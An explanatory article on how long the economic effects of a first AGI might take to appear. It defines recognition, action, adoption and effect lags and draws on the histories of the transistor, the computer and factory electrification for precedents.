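# How long after a first working AGI its social and economic effects would become visible

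## What is being asked, and how a delay is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Most forecasts about AGI predict when the first one will exist, and far fewer deal with what happens afterward. If a first AGI started running tomorrow on its developer's own computers, the rest of the world might notice changes in prices, jobs and output within weeks, or ten years might pass before anyone could point to a clear difference.

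There are precedents for a long wait. Physicists at Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947, yet computers lifted US productivity growth only in the mid-1990s. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that AI may turn out to resemble the transistor economically, though his point was how widely the gains would spread. There are also reasons to expect a short wait. Developers can distribute software almost instantly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch.

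### An ability and an effect

The term AGI describes what a system can do. Transformative AI, which people often confuse with it, means AI whose effects on society are as large as those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky proposed that idea in 2016, and forecasters often quantify it, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, instead call AI "transformative" if it could bring any practically irreversible change to most important parts of life. They reserve "radically transformative" for a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

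A forecast of transformative AI therefore has the delay already inside it. A forecast of AGI does not, and the delay comes on top.

Some definitions fall in between. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) deals with AI that people can quickly train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. A system that cost thousands of dollars an hour would not qualify, however capable it was.

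Cost alone could account for years of delay. The 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* gives the example of a human-level system that would be a laboratory curiosity at $1,000 an hour but would change the economy at $1 an hour. At the time, the computing power that a dollar bought was growing by about 27 percent a year, and AI algorithms were becoming twice as efficient every nine months. Over two years at those rates, computing power per dollar would grow by a factor of about 1.6 and algorithmic efficiency by about 6.3, which together would cut the price roughly tenfold. Going from $1,000 to $1 takes three tenfold cuts, or about six years. Nobody knows the starting price, and the delay depends heavily on it. The same trends would take two years from $10 an hour and ten years from $100,000. According to the essay, developers would also need enough chips to run millions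 of copies, systems that work reliably without supervision, and robot bodies for some jobs.

Sarma and colleagues divide the whole path into three stages:

- *Capability existence*: a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- *Operational deployment*: people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working, but broad effects on society have yet to appear.
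- *Societal transformation onset*: AI begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and on a significant scale.

Computer scientists mostly forecast when AGI will exist, while economists mostly forecast when it will change the economy. Sarma and colleagues say that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Much of the apparent disagreement over AGI dates comes from this difference, although they add that people who share a definition still disagree a good deal.

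Which stage matters depends on what one is worried about. A few expert-level systems in a single laboratory might be enough to help someone design a biological weapon, while massive change across the economy would take many millions of copies.

### Four lags with one starting point

RAND's scheme has no separate step for when outsiders find out, or for when a government or large firm responds. Both could happen long before the economy changes, and they may matter most to anyone hoping to prepare. It therefore helps to measure four delays, all starting from the first working system. This is the first device or program that does the thing at all, whether or not outsiders know about it.

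| Delay | It ends when | Evidence that dates it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag | informed outsiders broadly agree that the system works and matters | independent tests, expert statements, press reports |
| Action lag | a government or large firm commits major resources because of it | budgets, contracts, orders, laws |
| Adoption lag | a stated share of people, firms or machines use it | censuses, surveys, sales records |
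| Effect lag | its effects show in economy-wide statistics | national accounts, productivity and employment figures |

The four delays share a starting point, so adding them together would count the same years several times. They also need not end in the order the table lists them. For example, a government can fund a device while most experts still doubt it.

Action is usually the easiest to date, because budgets and contracts carry dates. Recognition is the hardest, because "broadly agree" has no precise threshold and some experts always hold out. An adoption lag is meaningful only if it specifies the share of adopters. For example, the lag until a tenth of factories had electric motors is shorter than the lag until half of them did.

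The choice of starting point can also change the answer by decades. Mary Daly, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2026), asked whether AI faces as long a wait as electricity did. She answered that it may, but that "we are already well into it", because AI research goes back to the 1940s and 1950s. By that count, some seventy or eighty years of the delay have already passed. If the count starts at the first AGI instead, the delay may have only just begun or may not have begun at all, and people already dispute which. Sarma and colleagues note that AI abilities may stay jagged, exceptional in some fields and poor in others, and in that case the "first working system" would emerge over a period of years, with no single starting date.

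### Why useful technologies spread slowly

Economists call inventions like electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe them as technologies that many industries use, that have room to keep improving, and that make research more productive in the industries that use them. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes steam engines, semiconductors and the internet among its examples. AGI would almost certainly qualify, so the history of these technologies is the natural place to look for precedents.

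Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users, and it usually follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, fast in the middle, slow again as few non-users remain. The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic one,

share of users = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where t is the year, m is the year when half of the possible users have adopted, and k sets the speed. The slow start is longer than most people would guess. If a technology takes 20 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its users, the same formula puts the climb from 1 to 10 percent at about 11 years. Throughout those 11 years the technology works, some people depend on it, and at least nine in ten possible users do without it.

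The speed of adoption varies widely. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the landline telephone took 60 years to reach 80 percent adoption, electric power 33, colour television 15 and social media 12. AGI may not continue this trend towards faster adoption, because a firm that hands its accounts to a machine has to change much more than a household that buys a television.

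Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, explains why sensible people wait to adopt a new technology. A potential user is almost always choosing between adopting now and adopting later, rather than between adopting and never adopting. The benefits arrive gradually over the life of the technology, while much of the cost comes at the start and can't be recovered. This includes training staff, buying software and rearranging work, which economists call complementary investment. When the benefits are uncertain, waiting a year to see how others fare is valuable in itself.

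Suppliers cause delay too. Hall describes a 1957 study by the economist Zvi Griliches of hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed, in the American Midwest. Expected profit explained much of the difference between states in how fast farmers adopted it, but farmers could not start until seed companies had bred a variety for their area. Adoption may also slow because the older technology improves in response to competition, as sailing ships did when steamships threatened them in the nineteenth century.

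Some of these brakes might be weaker for AGI. A system that can do most work could presumably do some of the adapting and retraining itself, and Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that very capable AI would help deploy itself. This is a reason to doubt that the old delays will repeat, but it is not enough to estimate the new one.

### How big an effect has to be before anyone can see it

Even a technology in wide use can be invisible in economic statistics. The usual measure is labour productivity, or output per hour worked, and a simple rule gives the size of the gain:

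gain in productivity ≈ share of all work affected × average cost saving on that work.

If a technology cuts the cost of 20 percent of all work by 25 percent, the economy becomes about 5 percent more productive (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05). The share of work affected matters as much as the size of the saving. Kishtainy (2025) explains in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that steam engines added little to British growth before 1830 because the industries that used them early on were a small fraction of the economy.

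A 5 percent increase in economic output is a lot of money, but whether anyone notices it depends on how quickly it comes. It adds about 0.25 percentage points to annual growth if spread over 20 years, and about 1.6 if spread over 3.

Those amounts have to be distinguished from the ordinary variation in yearly growth. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* series for 1994 to 2018, yearly growth ranged from 0.0 percent in 2011 to 4.3 percent in 2002. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was about 1.25 points. That somewhat overstates the noise because the data include the computer boom; in the calm years from 2011 to 2018, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points. Under a rough statistical test, a change counts as real once the new average differs from the old one by two standard errors, which requires (2 × standard deviation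 ÷ change in growth)² years of data.

| The 5 percent gain arrives over | Added to yearly growth | Years of data needed, with the variation of 1994–2018 | Years of data needed, with the variation of 2011–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.24 points | about 105 | about 18 |
| 10 years | 0.49 points | about 26 | about 4 |
| 3 years | 1.6 points | 2 to 3 | less than 1 |

The gain would be easy to detect in the three-year case, but in the slow case all of it could pass without economists ever being able to detect it. Adoption along an S-curve would make detection only slightly easier. If the climb from 10 to 90 percent of users takes 20 years, the addition to growth peaks at about 0.27 percentage points.

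These waiting times are probably too short. The test assumes that economists know the old average exactly and that one year's growth is unrelated to the next, but productivity growth stays high or low for long stretches. Early figures are also unreliable. In March 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8 percent. Nineteen days later the figure was 1.8 percent, according to Trading Economics. That routine revision of one point in the annual rate changed the level of productivity by about a quarter of one percent, as much as the slow technology would add in a year.

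The 1990s are a useful check on the fast case. US productivity growth averaged 0.9 percent in 1994 and 1995, 2.0 percent in the next two years and 3.4 percent from 1998 to 2004, a larger jump than 1.6 points. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applied a statistical model that looks for shifts between high-growth and low-growth periods to only the data up to 1997. The odds of a high-growth period were rising, but the model could not establish with certainty that one had begun, even with revised data that are clearer than anything available at the time. An acceleration that builds gradually can stay in doubt for its first two years even when it turns out to be very large.

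A rise in productivity is also easier to detect than to explain. In the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 17.3 percent, but no invention caused the rise. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output fell at an annual rate of 35.0 percent and hours worked fell faster, at 44.6 percent. Productivity growth then went from about 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022. Some economists credit technology, but Philip Luck argues in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that firms were mostly shedding surplus workers they had kept on through the pandemic. Measuring an effect lag requires both a date when growth rose and a good argument that the technology raised it.

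The 5 percent example is modest for AGI, which by definition could do most valuable work. If people used AGI for half of all work and it halved the cost of that work, the same rule gives a gain of 25 percent. Even spread over 20 years, that gain would add about 1.1 points to growth each year, and the rough test would detect it in about five years if growth varied as much as it did in 1994–2018. An AGI that spread as slowly as older technologies could therefore still show up in the figures sooner than they did, provided that people used it on that scale.

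The rule covers only savings on work that people already do. It leaves out new products, such as a drug for a disease that had no treatment, and these often enter official statistics late. US national accounts did not count software spending as investment until a 1999 revision, according to The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996*.

Faster research is the more serious omission. A cost saving raises output once, whereas better research could raise the growth rate for as long as discoveries continue. If AGI added 0.25 points a year in this way, the figures for the first 20 years would look the same as the slow case in the table, and nobody could tell from them that the gains would continue.

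## The transistor and the computer, 1947 to 2004

The transistor is the usual precedent for a long wait between an invention and its effects. In a circuit, it can amplify, using a weak electrical signal to control a stronger one, and it can switch a current on and off. Computers depend on the switching because they handle information as ones and zeros. Until the late 1940s, engineers used vacuum tubes for both jobs. Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* (2022) explains that tubes were bulky and fragile and used a great deal of power.

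John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, physicists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, got the first transistor to work on December 16, 1947. Brattain wrapped gold foil around a plastic wedge, slit the foil with a razor to make two contacts very close together, and lowered them onto a piece of germanium, a semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's *1947*, the voltage on one contact controlled the current through the other, and the device amplified a signal up to 100 times. The two men showed it to Bell Labs' managers a week later.

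### Who noticed, and when

Bell Labs then kept the transistor secret for six months. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's role in microelectronics, reports that Bell Labs did not tell even the military until a week before the public announcement, because it feared that the government would classify the device. Bell Labs could keep the secret because the government had not funded the research.

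The announcement came at a press conference in New York on June 30, 1948. Reporters listened through headphones to a voice amplified by transistors and heard a radio that worked without tubes. The next day the New York Times gave the story four and a half inches at the bottom of page 46, in a column called "The News of Radio". The item, quoted by the IT History Society, described "a device called a transistor, which has several applications in radio". The press conference itself may partly explain the brief coverage. PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999) describes it as long and technical, with little about what the transistor might be for.

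Specialists reacted within weeks. The journal Physical Review published the inventors' papers by July 15. Five days later Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor to scientists, including Seymour Benzer, whose group at Purdue University had been trying to build one. "We had no idea of this," Benzer told Brattain. The trade magazine Electronics put the inventors on its September cover. The recognition lag among specialists was therefore about seven to nine months, mostly because of secrecy.

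Even after people accepted that transistors worked, it was hard to know that they would replace rival components. In 1956 the computer maker Sperry Rand, one of the best-informed companies in the world on the subject, announced that the magnetic amplifier would make both tubes and transistors obsolete. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*, the company brought out computers built with magnetic amplifiers in 1960 and 1961, and offered its first transistor computer only in December 1961, fourteen years after the transistor was invented.

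Some organisations acted much sooner. The US government moved to give Bell a research contract as soon as it heard of the transistor, roughly half a year after the first one worked. By 1952 Western Electric (AT&T's manufacturing arm) and a few other firms had made about 90,000 transistors, mostly for the military. The action lag is roughly half a year if the contract counts as a major commitment, and about four years if only a factory counts.

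### What else people had to invent

In April 1952 AT&T also spent nine days teaching more than 100 engineers and managers how to make transistors. They came from 40 companies that had each paid a $25,000 licence fee, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952: Bell Labs Licenses Transistor Technology*. The small firms among them included Texas Instruments and the company that became Sony.

The transistor needed years of further development after its invention in 1947. The first design relied on delicate wire contacts, so manufacturers moved to William Shockley's junction transistor, which was made of layers of semiconductor. Western Electric was producing it by 1952. Early transistors used germanium, which was expensive and worked only in a narrow range of temperatures. Silicon tolerated more heat but was hard to purify. Texas Instruments sold the first silicon transistors in 1954,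 but the industry did not produce more silicon devices than germanium ones until 1966.

The first consumer product to use a transistor was a hearing aid, which Sonotone sold for $229.50 in late 1952. AT&T had waived its licence fees for hearing-aid makers, and customers would pay a high price because transistors saved them a lot of money on batteries. By 1954, 97 percent of hearing aids used only transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952: Transistorized Consumer Products Appear*. Adoption in this small market was therefore nearly complete seven years after the transistor's invention in 1947.

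Most people first encountered the transistor in a pocket radio. The Regency TR-1 went on sale in October 1954 for $49.95. It sounded worse than other portable radios, but Americans bought more than 100,000 of them. Japanese firms then brought prices down, and in 1959 the United States imported more than six million radios from Japan, according to TWICE, a consumer electronics magazine. Transistor radios thus went on sale seven years after the transistor was invented and became common after about twelve. They gave the public a pocket-sized radio, but the transistor's effects on work came through computers, which needed transistors by the thousand.

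A single transistor was quite reliable by 1960, but a machine with many parts still broke down too often, frequently at the connections between them. The integrated circuit solved this by putting many components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to manufacture it.

Private customers doubted that it would pay. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against integrated circuits for its main new line of computers. The government took the risk instead. In 1962 the space agency NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. Slomovic's figures trace the handover to private buyers:

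| Year | Sales of integrated circuits | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% |

The early orders were large and paid well, so manufacturers could learn by making the circuits, and costs fell. It is hard to say how much time this saved. Slomovic considers the view that public money brought the industry forward by a few years at most, since telephone exchanges and large computers would eventually have needed the same parts. But a buyer who cares more about weight and reliability than about price can clearly sustain a technology through years when hardly anyone else wants it.

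### Computers at work

Computers were in use before they had transistors. The Census Bureau bought its first one, the Univac I, in 1951, and it ran on vacuum tubes. Transistors made computers smaller, cheaper and more dependable, and by 1960 most new models used them. But computers still belonged to large organisations, and specialists operated them.

This changed after 1971, when Intel introduced the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip. Hobbyists were the first to build small computers around it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) dates the first mass-market personal computers to 1977, thirty years after the transistor.

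The Census Bureau began asking Americans about computers in 1984. The figures below cover workers aged 18 and over and come from two reports by Kominski, both titled *Computer Use in the United States* (1988 and 1991), and from *Percentage of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (2008), a table by NCES, the US government's education statistics centre.

| Year | Share using a computer at work | Years since the first transistor | Years since the first mass-market personal computers |
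|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 24.6% | 37 | 7 |
| 1989 | 36.8% | 42 | 12 |
| 1993 | 45.8% | 46 | 16 |
| 1997 | 49.4% | 50 | 20 |
| 2003 | 56.1% | 56 | 26 |

Computers reached half of all workers a little over 50 years after the transistor and a little over 20 years after the personal computer. Homes were further behind. *Access Denied* (Kominski and Newburger, 1999) found that the share of households with a computer rose from 8 percent in 1984 to 37 percent in 1997.

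These measures are generous because the survey question was "Do you use a computer at your main job?", so someone who looked up a stock number counted the same as a programmer. The share of workers using computers was still well below 100 percent when its growth slowed, from about 2.4 percentage points a year before 1993 to about one point a year afterwards. The kind of work people did explains much of this. In 2003 about 80 percent of managers and professionals used a computer at work, against 26 percent of workers in production and transport, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005).

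### Solow's paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Roughly three in ten American workers were using computers by then, and firms were buying them rapidly. The line became famous because productivity growth was so weak. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US labour productivity grew by only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, about 2.25 percentage points less than from 1950 to 1972.

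The upturn described earlier began soon after, around 1995, so the effect lag was about 48 years from the transistor and 19 from the personal computer. It took a few more years before anyone could be confident of the upturn. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in July 1996 that the transistor and the integrated circuit had "fundamentally changed the structure of the American economy". In January 2000, David found that most of the optimists among academic economists were still waiting to see whether the improvement would last.

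Economists use growth accounting to work out how much of such a change is due to computers. The method splits growth in output per hour into the part due to more equipment per worker, the part due to better-trained workers, and a remainder called total factor productivity, which covers everything else that lets people make more from the same inputs. For any one kind of equipment the rule is roughly

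contribution to growth ≈ share of national income that the equipment earns × yearly growth in the amount of it.

Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Federal Reserve, applied this to 1987–1993. Computer hardware earned about 0.9 percent of national income and grew by 17 percent a year, so it contributed about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. Software earned 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent a year, which added about 0.11 points, for a total of about 0.26. Solow could not have seen a change of that size, because by the rough statistical test described earlier, economists would need about 15 years of unusually calm data to detect it, or about 90 years of data with ordinary variation.

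Stephen Oliner and Sichel repeated the exercise for the late 1990s in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). Labour productivity growth was about one percentage point higher in the second half of the decade than in the first. They attributed about two thirds of the increase to information technology, counting both its use across the economy and the rapid efficiency gains of the firms that made computers. The causes of growth after 2000 are less clear. In *Explaining a Productive Decade* (2007), Oliner, Sichel and Kevin Stiroh gave information technology a smaller role from 2000 onward, and thought that cost cutting by firms under profit pressure had also raised productivity. Computers therefore caused only part of the revival of 1995 to 2004.

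### Three explanations for the wait

Some economists thought the gains existed all along but the statistics missed them, and there is some evidence for this. US accounts were late to count software as investment, and David points out that new products appear unusually fast during a technological transition, when official price indexes are least able to keep up with them. But mismeasurement doesn't easily explain the timing, because the errors would have had to grow for two decades and then stop growing around 1995 to produce both the slump and the recovery.

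Sichel argued that computers were too small a part of the economy to add much to growth. Computing equipment growing 16 percent a year would have to earn about 6 percent of national income to add a full percentage point to economic growth, and in the early 1990s it earned 1.6 percent. This explanation fits the timing well, because computers' share of income grew as firms bought more of them.

David accepted the arithmetic but thought the real puzzle was why everything else had slowed down. Total factor productivity had grown by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Computers' small share explains why they did not offset that collapse, but not why it happened. David added that the calculation assumes computers earn a normal return for their owners and have no wider benefits, which would itself be puzzling for a general-purpose technology.

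David's own explanation was that firms reorganise slowly, which he had first proposed by analogy with the electrification of factories. A computer on a desk does little until the firm changes how it handles orders, trains its staff and decides who does what, and David thought such changes usually take decades. Firms also waste some of the effort on arrangements that fail.

The adoption figures fit this account. Computer use at work spread fastest between 1984 and 1993, when productivity growth was poor, and growth improved after the spread had slowed. If having computers were enough to raise productivity, the gains should have come earlier.

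Much of the reorganising may also have happened through new firms replacing old ones, which takes a long time. Esposito and Zhang calculate that firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of American workers on payrolls by 1998. From 1982 to 1998, brand-new firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of about a million a year. In the industries most exposed to automation, the older firms fell behind in the first half of the 1980s. The evidence that new firms later made up the difference there is too imprecise to rely on. New firms supply many jobs in any period, so computers cannot account for all of the 42 percent.

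These explanations are compatible, and David (1999), in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, treats all three as likely effects of a single transition. A firm that has not yet worked out how to use computers will buy few of them, which keeps their share of the economy small. The time its staff spend learning to use them will not appear in the statistics as output.

### The productivity J-curve

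Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modeled that last point in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm builds a machine for its own use, national accounts count the machine as output, but they mostly leave out the lasting value the firm creates when it spends a year redesigning its procedures and training its staff.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of goods a year. It buys computers and takes 10 employees off their usual work for two years to redesign the business around the computers. Each year, their redesign work is worth the 10 units they would otherwise have made. In the third year they go back to their old jobs, and the redesigned firm produces 112 units.

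| | Goods produced | Value of the redesign work | Measured output per employee | Output per employee with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Year 3 onward | 112 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent at first, although the employees are as productive as ever. It then jumps by 24 percent, twice the real improvement. On a graph, the dip and rise look roughly like a letter J. Total factor productivity is further distorted in the later years, because the accounts include the extra goods but omit the redesign as one of the inputs that produced them.

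Nobody records this kind of investment directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred it from the stock market. If investors value a firm's computers and everything built around them at far more than the computers cost, the difference is an estimate of the hidden assets. They found that counting the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software made US total factor productivity 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than in the official figures. Such a large gap forty years after the personal computer suggests that firms were still adding to their hidden investment faster than the official figures could catch up. However, the estimate depends on share prices, which may also be high because a firm has little competition or because investors are too optimistic.

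The J-curve is unlikely to explain all of Solow's paradox, though it is sometimes offered as a full solution. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for ten years, it would have to rise from nothing to about a tenth of output. To explain the whole slowdown in total factor productivity from 1966 to 1989, it would have had to exceed a quarter of output, and for much of that period few firms had computers to reorganise around. The J-curve can explain why computers were slow to show a benefit, but something else must have caused most of the slowdown that made the lack of a measured benefit so striking.

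### The transistor as a comparison for AGI

Altman has compared AI to the transistor several times. In an interview with Stratechery, a technology newsletter, he called the transistor his favourite historical analogy and said he expected AI to "seep everywhere" into products for consumers and businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that he said the transistor's value had spread through all of society as a productivity gain. In *Three Observations* he wrote that people now give little thought to transistors or the companies that make them.

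Altman uses the comparison to claim that AI will end up in nearly everything and that most of the benefit will go to the people who use it. He expects very large effects within a decade rather than fifty years, though he writes that the world never changes all at once and that people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. He suggests that by 2035 any one person should be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone together had in 2025.

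The transistor's history only partly supports the claim about who benefits. The gains spread widely in part because AT&T licensed the technology cheaply to its competitors and taught them to use it. AT&T was a regulated telephone monopoly, and from 1949 the Justice Department was suing it under antitrust law, so it had reasons to be generous that an AI developer might not share.

*Three Observations* gives a reason to expect a shorter delay with AI. Altman writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, whereas Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, brought a twofold gain every 18 months. At that rate, computing would have become about 65,000 times cheaper between the first microprocessor in 1971 and the productivity revival in 1995. At the rate Altman gives for AI, the same fall would take less than five years.

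If price was the main obstacle to adopting computers, this would shorten the wait greatly. It would shorten the delays that David describes much less, since cheaper chips did not make firms redesign their work any faster. The transistor was also only a component, and people had to invent the integrated circuit, the microprocessor and the personal computer before most workers had any use for it. An AGI could by definition already do most jobs when it first ran, so fewer further inventions would be needed before people could use it. Counting from the personal computer may therefore be the fairer comparison, and it gives an effect lag of about 19 years instead of 48.

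## Electric motors in factories, 1882 to 1930

In a short 1990 paper called "The Dynamo and the Computer", David first compared the slow arrival of benefits from computers with the electrification of American factories (a dynamo is an electric generator). *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, adapted Solow's remark to 1900, when people might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

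The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year. Factories probably first used an electric motor in 1883. Yet at the turn of the century only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, according to the newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and most factories still ran on steam. The figures below come from David and from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

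| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving factory machinery | Years since the first factory motor |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 6 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 16 |
| 1904 | 11% | 21 |
| 1909 | 25% | 26 |
| 1919 | 53% | 36 |
| 1929 | 78% | 46 |

### How factories used the motor

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, and other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floor above. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were working, and by various estimates this used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

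The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. This let the mill use power from a dam some distance upriver, but nothing else inside the building changed.

In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. With this arrangement, called group drive, one department could shut down while the others kept working. Devine reports that group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. This hardly affected the price of the goods, because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of producing them, so even a 25 percent saving lowered that cost by less than 1 percent.

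The large gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. This mattered because moving materials took more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill, according to an estimate cited in *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025). Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and have a single storey. Cranes could travel where the belts had been, and a faulty motor stopped only one machine.

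The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The reports came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, so an ordinary factory would probably have gained less.

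By 1904, about 20 years after the first factory motor, most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools. It did not become the usual method until after the First World War. The engineers had foreseen the eventual result but overlooked the obstacles to it, a kind of mistake David calls "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness.

### The surge of the 1920s

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by only 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919, then by 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few isolated inventions are unlikely to have caused the speedup. Across the whole private economy, total factor productivity also rose, by about 22 percent over the decade. The effect lag was therefore about 37 years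 from the first sale of electricity, compared with 48 for the transistor.

David had a mathematical reason to expect the largest gains late. In a simple version of the argument, a technology cuts costs by a fraction s wherever firms use it, and a share f of production uses it. The average cost is then 1 − s × f, and

productivity growth = s × (yearly rise in f) ÷ (1 − s × f).

On an S-shaped curve, adoption (f) rises fastest at the halfway point. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because the denominator shrinks as f grows. If the saving is 25 percent, the peak comes at about 54 percent adoption. Electric motors passed the halfway mark in American factories shortly before 1919.

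The timing fits, but this arithmetic cannot explain such an abrupt change. The motors' share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points in the decade before 1919 and by 25 in the decade after, so if all motors had been equally useful, the two decades should have had similar gains. David argues that total horsepower is the wrong measure because many of the earlier motors only turned shafts. He found that the surge was strongly associated with the move to motors on individual machines. But nobody collected full national figures on which drive system factories used, so Devine had to date the change from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools.

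Estimates that Damron cites, one of them David's, attribute between a quarter and half of the 1920s gain in manufacturing productivity to electrification, or about 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points a year. David and Wright attribute much of the rest to changes in the labour market. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had more reason to save labour and keep reliable workers, at a time when good business conditions encouraged them to build new plants. The war may also have delayed investment that would otherwise have spread the gains over a longer period.

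### Why owners waited

An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had little reason to scrap them, and David and Wright consider this the main cause of slow adoption before the 1920s. Unit drive was also expensive to install. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while machines sharing a motor rarely all needed full power at once. Electricity companies found it easier to win over firms that were building new factories.

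For a long time, electricity was also too expensive or unavailable. In 1891 steam was still cheaper for plants that used a lot of power. According to David, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. At those rates the price fell by about four fifths, most of it after 1902. Steam turbines made large power stations cheaper to run, and regional networks gave them more customers. Factories bought the electricity for 36 percent of their motor capacity in 1909 and for 57 percent in 1919.

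Machine tools had to change too. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for unit drive. Manufacturers also needed advice, since a new motor did not raise output unless someone worked out how to use it. To win customers, the Detroit Edison Company offered in 1905 to lend them motors and do the engineering and installation for free.

Countries that started later often moved faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japanese cotton spinners were using electric motors by 1903, and by 1930 Japan's factories had gone further than American ones in switching to electric power. David and Wright think later adopters could copy a finished design without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. Many small Japanese workshops had also never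 mechanised, so they had no steam engines to write off.

### The objection that computers are different

Some economists thought that electricity and computers had too little in common to be usefully compared. Jack Triplett argued that computer prices were falling much faster than electricity prices had, so economists could learn little about computers from the slow spread of unit drive. Others pointed out that computers were spreading faster, which was true on a simple measure. Electricity's share of factory power took 25 years to rise from about 0.5 to 38 percent, while computers' share of the services that firms got from all their equipment took 18 years to make the same rise.

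David replied in 2000 that it was fairer to compare computers with the motors that drove individual tools and machines. Those motors' share of factory horsepower grew by 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. On prices, he cited Sichel's estimate that the cost of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993. Electricity prices fell by 7.0 percent a year from 1899 to 1948. Triplett thought that Sichel's figure missed much of the improvement in computers, but David answered that ever larger programs were using up the extra speed.

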